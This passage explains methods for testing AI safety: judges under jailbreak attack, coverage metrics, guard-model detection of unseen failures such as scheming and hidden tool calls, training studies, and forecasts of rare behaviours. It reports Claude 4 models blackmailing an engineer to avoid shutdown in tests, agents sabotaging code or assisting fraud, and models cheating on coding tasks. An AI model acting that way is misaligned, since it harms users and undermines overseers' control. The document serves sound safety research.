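Checking the labels a classifier is uncertain about, as Google's guide recommends, takes little work but would not have corrected most of the errors here. The judge had marked only 29 replies as unknown, and all 43 false alarms were among the replies it had labeled unsafe rather than unknown.

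### Judges and deliberate attacks

Judging is even harder when someone is trying to break the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) put 100 harmful requests to four open models, both directly and with four methods of attack, and had people label 6,642 of the replies. On average, automated safety judges did only slightly better than chance.

In that study, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out ordinary refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up most replies. The study shows that judges are bad at sorting real failures from false alarms among suspicious replies, where testers most need them, but it doesn't show that half of all verdicts are wrong.

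A judge's mistakes can make some attacks look more successful than they are. In Best-of-N, an attacker tries thousands of small random variations of a request, such as versions with individual characters altered, and keeps the reply that a judge scores as most harmful. Suppose the model never complies and the judge wrongly flags one safe reply in a thousand. In 10,000 attempts, the judge would flag about ten replies, and the attack would look successful. The same problem arises in any test that counts a prompt as failed after one flagged reply among thousands.

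The study recommends multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. Many attacks' success rates fell considerably after this correction. It accounts for false alarms but not for harmful replies that the judge missed.

### Neuron coverage

Testers can group prompts by category or by documented claim without looking inside the model. Those with access to its internals can instead measure how much of the network a set of prompts uses.

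The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers record which lines of code their tests have run. An untested line might contain a bug. This is little help with a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same code and the learned behaviour is in the numbers. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed neuron coverage. A neuron is a small unit of the network that computes one number from its inputs, and it counts as covered if that number exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test. For a network with neurons $N$ and a set of tests $T$,

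$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

All 10,000 MNIST test digits together activated between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three small networks. That seemed to leave room for improvement, so other researchers began to generate tests to activate the remaining neurons.

Covering more neurons did not clearly help testers find more faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from searching for adversarial examples, inputs altered on purpose to fool a network. A tester who looks for such inputs will find faults whether or not coverage goes up.

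Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this directly. They modified two standard attacks to also activate more neurons, and produced 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks that recognised images or steered a car. Higher coverage was strongly associated with finding more faults in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the association was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the images look less natural. The researchers warn against making high coverage the goal, but they don't claim that the measure is useless, and the networks they tested were small and of an older kind.

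Later measures have had more basic problems. Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the threshold with a measure of how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this score can fall when testers add tests. For example, if a neuron's outputs on two tests are +10 and −10, their variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

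Yuan and colleagues avoid the drop by ignoring any test that would lower the score. The final score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could reduce it by as much as 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Coverage of harmful concepts

Language models pose another difficulty because most of their internal activity is unrelated to safety. A recipe and a poem activate different neurons, so adding both to a safety test raises its neuron coverage without testing safety.

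Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to measure only the relevant activity. They run 100 harmful prompts through a model and record its hidden states, the long lists of numbers that its middle layers compute for each prompt. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the 64 directions in which these states differ most. For a new prompt $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, the activation of direction $j$ is

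$$f_j(x) = v_j^{T}\,(h(x) - \mu_0),$$

where $v_j$ is the direction and $\mu_0$ is the average state of the 100 prompts. Some directions seem to match recognisable subjects, such as weapons or self-harm.

RACC calculates six coverage scores from these activations. Three treat the directions separately. They measure how many directions at least one prompt activates strongly, how many are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and how much of each direction's range the prompts cover. The other three measure combinations, including the share of pairs of directions that at least one prompt activates together. That score is much like pairwise coverage, except that its factors come from the model's internal states.

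Wei and colleagues wanted a measure that would rise when testers added successful jailbreaks but hardly change when they added rewordings or harmless prompts. They tested RACC on three open models with prompts from SORRY-Bench and ORBench-Toxic. The table shows the average increase in RACC's six scores and in five neuron-based scores for each kind of prompt added.

| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron scores, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron scores, ORBench |
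|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |

Harmless prompts raised the neuron-based scores the most, which is the opposite of what a safety tester needs. The original neuron coverage score could barely rise because the starting prompts already covered at least 99% of the neurons. RACC did much better, although on ORBench the rewordings still raised its score more than half as much as new harmful prompts did.

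The scores can help testers decide which prompts to run first. Wei and colleagues built a pool in which half the prompts were useful ones from SORRY-Bench and the rest were rewordings and harmless prompts, then used each measure to select half of the pool. About 75% of the prompts selected by RACC's scores for separate directions were useful, compared with 25% for the neuron-based scores and an expected 50% for random choice.

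However, RACC scores seem to reflect a prompt's subject more than its intent. In one case study, the prompt that most increased the score for pairs of directions was a reasonable question about how the assistant protected users' data from hackers, although it came from a collection of supposedly toxic prompts.

The larger limitation is that the 100 starting prompts determine what RACC can measure. When Wei and colleagues built the directions from two types of risk and then tested prompts about two others, the scores were 25% lower than for prompts about the original two. They take this as a sign that the measure responds to the right concepts. But prompts about a danger missing from the starting set would also get a low score, and a tester using the scores to choose prompts might leave them out.

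The experiments used models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. RACC also requires access to a model's hidden states, which companies rarely share, so outside researchers such as Moshood and colleagues could not have used it on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

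## Whether more varied training data helps with unseen kinds of failure

A guard model can miss a danger that its training examples leave out, just as a coverage score built from a fixed set of harmful prompts can. Developers can keep adding examples of every failure they know about, but it is hard to find out whether this prepares the model for unknown ones.

Commercial models are hard to test on unseen kinds of failure because they have already trained on vast safety datasets. A researcher would first have to discover several kinds of failure missing from all of those datasets. Developers would then probably train the next generation of models on those failures, and the test would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues avoid this problem by training their own guard models and leaving seven well-known kinds of failure out of the training data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of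 Distribution), measures how many of the omitted failures the guard models catch.

### Seven kinds of failure left out of training

The training set has 85,164 conversations. The researchers took the users' messages from a public collection, had a language model answer them with varying degrees of harmful intent, and had a second model score how harmful each answer really was. They used the scores to label conversations safe or unsafe, then fine-tuned open models to tell the two apart. The test sets contain the omitted failures:

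- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a simple cipher;
- false claims about tools, as when the assistant says that a failed call succeeded;
- hidden tool calls, as when a user asks whether 17 is a prime number and the assistant first emails the user's data to someone else;
- computer code with security holes;
- scheming, in which the assistant writes out a harmful plan, and how to avoid detection, before it replies;
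- extreme sycophancy, a cruder version of GPT-4o's flattery;
- controlling replies, which subtly push users towards actions that harm them.

A guard model gives each conversation $x$ a score $S(x)$, and conversations above some threshold $t$ count as unsafe. The researchers set $t$ so that 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind scored above it, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations above the same threshold:

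$$P_{x \sim \text{safe}}\big(S(x) > t\big) = 0.01, \qquad \text{recall} = P_{x \sim \text{unsafe}}\big(S(x) > t\big).$$

The guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind and an average of 31.3% across the seven unseen kinds. The paper reports a higher average recall, 38.8%, because it includes the familiar conversations.

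The guard model caught 0.6% of the false claims about tools and none of the 1,998 pieces of insecure code. Both rates are below the 1% at which it flags harmless conversations. It caught 82.7% of controlling replies. These may be the least novel of the seven omitted kinds of failure, because a judge model that searched the training set for each kind flagged controlling replies in 7.8% of the conversations it checked, and each of the other six in at most 3%. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge.

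### Detecting that a conversation is unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much a conversation differs from the training data, whether or not the conversation looks harmful. Feng and colleagues added two main kinds of detector to their guard models.

The first uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They fine-tuned a model to predict the safe training conversations, including the user's side, and then ran it on new ones. For a conversation with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the usual definition of perplexity is

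$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Unusual conversations should score higher.

Averaging over the whole conversation works well for sycophancy, because flattering words appear throughout the reply. A false claim about a tool may take up only one sentence, so it may barely change the average. If an ordinary token counts as 1 and a surprising one as 5, ten surprising tokens in a 200-token conversation raise the average only from 1 to 1.2.

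The second detector uses the guard model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. It works in three steps:

1. Run the safe training conversations through the guard model and record the activations $h$ of its final layer at the last token.
2. Calculate their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
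3. For a new conversation $x$, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(h(x)-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ adjusts each difference for how much the activations normally vary. If the activations vary independently, a difference of 3 adds 9 under the square root for an activation with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.09 for one with a standard deviation of 10. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a similar formula, but measures the distances to the centre of the safe examples and the centre of the unsafe examples, and keeps the smaller one.

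To combine the two, Feng and colleagues multiplied the detector's score $D(x)$ by a weight $\lambda$ and added the result to the guard model's score $G(x)$:

$$G(x) + \lambda D(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ matters because typical Mahalanobis distances run from 50 to 100, while the guard model's scores are much smaller. The researchers chose the largest $\lambda$ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and didn't tune it on the omitted failures. When they used both detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them. The table shows recall for Gemma 2 9B.

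| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
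| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Jailbreaks and scheming account for more than two-thirds of the improvement with both detectors. The guard model still misses nearly all of the failures that it almost always missed before.

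The gain also depends on the model. Adding both detectors raised the published average from 36.0% to 43.5% for Qwen2.5 32B, but only from 40.4% to 40.8% for Gemma 2 27B. The researchers suspect they trained the Gemma 2 27B model with unsuitable settings. With a stricter limit of 0.5% false alarms, the detectors added only one or two points for Gemma 2 9B. A busy product might well need a limit that strict, since 1% of a million conversations is 10,000 false alarms.

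The choice of activations also mattered. The researchers tried six versions of the Mahalanobis detector, and all but the best improved the average by less than two points. They report results for all six on the same test sets, so part of the best version's advantage may be luck.

Still, the detectors compare well with the alternatives. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model with neither. Running five guard models and keeping the highest score made little difference, because the five tended to give similar scores. It lowered the average for Gemma 2 9B from 38.8% to 37.1% and raised it for Qwen2.5 7B from 32.0% to 33.5%.

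### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The benchmark's 500 harmless Swahili conversations measure how often the detectors flag text that is merely unfamiliar. The guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with perplexity and 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance, so a product using that second combination would have blocked or reported nearly every Swahili conversation.

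They then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data that defines normal for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms fell to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples were probably enough because they added some variation along the direction that separates Swahili activations from English ones, and the detector's formula gives less weight to differences along directions in which the normal data varies.

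The fix takes little effort once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. But 7.6% is still far above the 1% that English speakers face, and the next unfamiliar language or file format could need its own examples. The benchmark also has no unsafe conversations in Swahili. Once the detector treats Swahili as normal, catching harm in that language may depend mostly on the guard model, which had no Swahili training examples.

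### Training on six kinds of failure and testing on the seventh

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than these models did, and perhaps a model trained on enough kinds learns to recognise failures in general. Feng and colleagues tested this by moving some of the omitted failures into the training set.

Some of the seven kinds of failure resemble one another, so comparing the new guard models with the original wouldn't show whether variety itself helps. For example, adding hidden tool calls to the training set raised recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, perhaps only because both involve tools. The researchers set up two comparisons for each kind of failure to separate the effect of variety from that of resemblance.

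In the "union" comparison, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the six other kinds, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" comparison, they trained a single guard model on the original data plus all six other kinds. Both approaches use the same training examples, so both benefit if one of the six kinds happens to resemble the seventh, which was left out of training. Only the all-but-one model can combine what it learns from different kinds, so if it catches more, the likely reason is the variety.

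| Kind tested | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

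These figures are again for Gemma 2 9B. More varied training data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little difference to three other kinds of failure, and insecure code still went almost undetected. For jailbreaks, the single model did worse than the six separate ones.

In all six models the researchers tried, the all-but-one version did better than the union on scheming but worse on controlling replies. In two of them, it caught fewer controlling replies than the original guard model, which had trained on none of the extra data. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety can help with certain unseen failures, but the effect is not robust and developers shouldn't rely on it alone.

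The comparison may understate the benefit of varied data. Each of the six models in the union can wrongly flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag as many as 6%, while the all-but-one model is limited to 1%. Even raising the original guard model's limit from 1% to 2% increased its published average from 38.8% to 44.1%. But some of the benefit could come from quantity rather than variety, because the all-but-one models had at least 8,000 extra training conversations and each model in the union had at most about 2,200.

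On average, adding six kinds of failure to the training data helped more with the seventh than adding both OOD detectors did (51.8% against 39.2%). But the detectors need no examples of new failures, and a developer could use both methods.

### What a guard model's results imply for the assistant

A guard model reads replies and an assistant writes them, so either can fail without the other. Feng and colleagues collected or generated the bad conversations on purpose, so their recall figures don't measure how often any assistant would lie about a tool. An assistant might never tell such a lie even if its guard model would miss it, or might tell one despite being able to recognise it.

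Their guard models are also small, and their labelled conversations all started from one collection of prompts. Still, pre-training had exposed these models to plenty of text about lies and software errors, yet after fine-tuning they didn't use that knowledge to judge a kind of conversation that the fine-tuning had left out. This makes it more plausible that an assistant's good behaviour might not extend to situations its safety training didn't cover, but only experiments on assistants can establish whether that happens.

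### A gap in Claude's safety training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap of this kind at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The scenarios let the models act through tools such as email, but nearly all of the models' safety training had been ordinary chat. The researchers think the models had no training for this situation and fell back on what they had learned in pre-training, including stories about dangerous AI.

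They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts, each showing an assistant resisting a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

Training on a much smaller dataset that was less like the tests worked equally well. Its three million tokens consist of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the assistant neither uses tools nor faces a dilemma itself. The model trained on these conversations also behaved better in a broader automated assessment than the models trained on near-copies of the tests.

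Most of the difference came from the quality of the advice. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without the last step of data preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data on these tests, so their best results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new tests.

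They also tested variety more directly. They took a set of harmful chat requests, kept the users' messages unchanged, and added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the task never required. Mixing these requests into training made behaviour on the blackmail tests and similar scenarios improve slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant.

A model can score well on a familiar test and still misbehave in unfamiliar situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on near-copies of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on near-copies of the tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four other failures in frontier models working as agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud,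 mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers.

### Training on health conversations improved behaviour elsewhere

The best evidence that good behaviour can carry over comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The team used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They wrote scoring guides for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated difficult conversations in 12 fields such as law, engineering and health. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A second model started from the same point and had the same amount of training, all of it standard.

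The first model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The evaluations included public benchmarks and OpenAI's internal tests, all developed independently of the special training data. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter test, the special 5% contained only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and the average change was 11.3 points. One of these evaluations used programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. The model's score on it, where higher is better, rose from 0.136 to 0.400. That is a large improvement from training on health conversations, but the model still cheated often.

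When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the conversations from all 12 fields but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the 15 traits, none of the ten evaluations they checked improved significantly. In this experiment, the earlier gains depended more on what the training rewarded than on the range of subjects it covered.

The model rewarded for the 15 traits also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Counting only prompts that both models answered, the rewarded model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, so refusals alone can't explain the improvement. On the 16 evaluations drawn from real users' conversations, it improved on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which may be closer to what users would notice.

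The evaluations may also be more similar to the training than they look. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that cheating on code and inventing a medical citation could both depend on a model's general tendency to be honest. The held-out tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) change the scenario, subject or format but keep the mechanism behind the failure, because a fix for one mechanism need not work for another. Success on such tests is weaker evidence about a failure with an entirely new cause.

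### Good examples that led to bad behaviour

Models can also carry a learned behaviour into contexts where it doesn't belong. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested the models in another context where the same behaviour was wrong. Checking each training example separately would have revealed no problem. On gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

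This is consistent with the health experiment, where narrow training also changed behaviour well outside its subject. The data in the fine-tuning study paired one context with another where the same habit does harm, so the study's rates don't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

In other cases, training hardly carries over. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose to behave well, another on the same number about systems that behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

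On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the three versions ranked as expected. On most of the chat tests, the first two scored about the same, and on one the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. On tests of the model as an agent, average scores for the three didn't differ significantly. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with documents about Claude's constitution combined with stories about well-behaved AI, which cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. This may be because their documents explained the reasons for good behaviour at length, but the training pipelines also differed in many other ways.

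Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to copy a stronger model's actions in customer-management software. One teacher followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and the other ignored them. The table shows how much the student's actions differed from its teacher's.

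| Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The student copied both teachers about equally well on tasks it had trained on, but had much more trouble copying the safe one on new tasks. A simulated drone showed the same pattern. However, the error measures how far the student's actions are from the teacher's, and an action can differ from the teacher's without being unsafe.

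The proposed explanation is that a small change in a task can require a large change in the safe way to do it. Moving a drone's destination slightly may barely alter the direct route, but the safe route could switch to the other side of an obstacle. Mathematicians measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it:

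$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{a \neq b} \frac{\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert}{\lVert a - b \rVert}.$$

The higher the constant, the less you can infer from an example about its neighbours. For a simple type of control system, Slutzky and colleagues prove that the constant can be arbitrarily many times higher with safety requirements than without. They don't prove that safety requirements always raise the constant, though in their simulations the requirements consistently did. If the same is true of language models, developers will need more varied examples to teach safe behaviour than to teach the task.

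### Predicting what training will change

Developers would have less need to test every side effect if they could predict which behaviours a new dataset will alter. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. They used 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a model acts on a value in a share $a$ of the relevant scenarios before training and a higher share $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

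$$\frac{a' - a}{1 - a},$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved. If the share falls, they divide by $a$ instead, so the effect can be as low as −1.

Values with similar descriptions did not reliably rise and fall together. The similarity of two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the effect that training on one value had on the other, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When similarity was measured from the models' activations as they applied the values, the correlation was 0.45. This second measure is useful for deciding which side effects to test first, but it is far too weak to replace the tests.

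A prediction may also need to account for what the model learned earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about how they should behave, with a different specification for each model, and then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, so no one could have predicted either model's values from the fine-tuning data alone.

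## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Some failures will remain however varied the training data is, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often they will happen. Counting them works only if the test is large enough to contain some. For the rarest failures, that can mean billions of trials.

Wu and Hilton use the term "low probability estimation" for estimating how often a model's output has some property, for inputs from a precisely specified distribution, when random sampling would almost never produce such an output. A method that can't count failures has to use other evidence, such as near misses, a deliberately unsafe copy of the model or the numbers inside the network. It also has to assume how that evidence relates to the failure, and the estimate's accuracy depends on that assumption.

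### Three kinds of rarity

A failure rate of one in a million can arise in at least three ways:

| What is rare | Share of prompts that can trigger the failure | Chance of failure each time someone sends one |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain |
| The reply | All of them | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A million random conversations would contain about one failure in each case. Suppose a tester instead sends 1,000 random prompts 1,000 times each, which is also a million trials. If only the reply is rare, the chance of seeing a failure is still about 63%. If both the prompt and the reply are rare, the chance drops to about 47%. If only the prompt is rare, it is 0.1%, because the test almost certainly doesn't include the prompt that triggers the failure.

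Repeating prompts is therefore never a better way to find a first failure than trying new ones. But it does measure how close each prompt comes to causing a failure, and some methods can extrapolate from those measurements.

### Elicitation probability and three measures of risk

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) covers the case where both the prompt and the reply may be rare. It starts from the elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces a specified behaviour when the model is sampled. Two prompts may both get refusals in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of $10^{-3}$ and the other $10^{-9}$. Comparing these probabilities can show which prompts came closest to failure, even when the test produced no failures.

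Suppose users send $n$ prompts with elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- worst-query risk, the largest of these probabilities, $\max_i p_i$;
- behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$, such as 50%;
- aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure if each prompt gets one reply, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$.

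Worst-query risk, behaviour frequency and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a behaviour, the worst-query risk is only 0.001% and the behaviour frequency is zero for any threshold above that, but the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one prompt elicits the behaviour, is 63%.

### Fitting a line to the riskiest prompts

All three measures depend heavily on the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one in $n$ prompts reaches or exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts can measure $Q(100)$ fairly well and $Q(1{,}000)$ roughly, but a developer may need to know $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$.

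Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that people also use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a shorter record, offers a way to extend the measurements. One of its main theorems concerns the largest of many independent draws from the same distribution. Under fairly general conditions, that maximum follows one of just three families of distributions, whatever the original distribution looked like. Jones and colleagues assume that it follows the Gumbel family, once they have converted each elicitation probability $p$ to a score:

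$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ and can take any value, so every forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. For a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the share of scores above $\psi$ is

$$S(\psi) = 1 - \exp\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}.$$

The approximation holds for high scores, because $1 - e^{-\varepsilon}$ is close to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$, with $a = -1/\beta$ and $b = \mu/\beta$. In the upper tail, $\ln S(\psi)$ is close to a line as long as the distribution of the maximum score tends towards a Gumbel distribution, even if the original scores don't follow one.

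The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every test prompt and convert it to a score.
2. Keep the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high.
3. Fit a line to the ten points by least squares, which gives $a$ and $b$.
4. Set $S$ to $1/n$ for the planned number of prompts, solve for the score, and convert it back to a probability.

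Since $\ln(1/n) = -\ln n$, the solution in the last step is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. (The paper prints the sign of $b$ the other way round, which doesn't follow from the equation before it.) Converting back gives

$$-\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor below 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts and the fitted line has $a = -8$. The factor is then $10^{-1/8}$, or about 0.75. If the line puts $Q(100)$ at $10^{-6}$, it puts $Q(1{,}000)$ at $10^{-4.5}$, since $6 \times 0.75 = 4.5$, and continues like this:

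| Number of prompts | $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 1 in 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 1 in 79 |

The same line also gives the other two measures. The behaviour frequency for a 1% threshold, meaning the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above 1%, would be about one in 660,000. The aggregate risk would be about 3% for 100,000 prompts and 26% for a million, even though the developer probably saw no failures in the test.

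Small errors in the measured values grow as the line is extended. Doubling the value for 1,000 prompts, with the value for 100 unchanged, would change the forecast for 100,000 prompts to 1 in 114. Halving it would change the forecast to about 1 in 1,200. Fitting ten points instead of two helps, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

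They chose the Gumbel family by analogy with training, where a model's average error falls predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They offer the analogy as intuition, so the main support for the straight line is that it fits. The line could fail if a rare type of prompt works differently from the rest. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a cipher that gets past the safeguards. A test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no such prompts, in which case a line fitted to its ten riskiest prompts won't account for them.

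### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the experiments concerned dangerous information about ten chemical and nine biological topics. For each topic, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with any request wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers removed those that contained the key word of the answer. They made forecasts from tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results from much larger sets. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all now long out of date.

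Estimating an elicitation probability by sampling takes many runs of the model, so the researchers mostly used a shortcut that takes only one. They calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, or the key word in that sentence.

In a second set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The system prompt varied across 100,000 versions, which gave the model different jobs and personalities.

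The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, where 1 means a forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Dangerous information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
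| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of the worst errors probably concerned risks too small to matter, because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny and the average error was below 0.02 on the ordinary probability scale.

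Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports a more favorable result, with 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 falling within a factor of ten of the actual value.

The line through the top ten underestimated the worst-query risk for dangerous information 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

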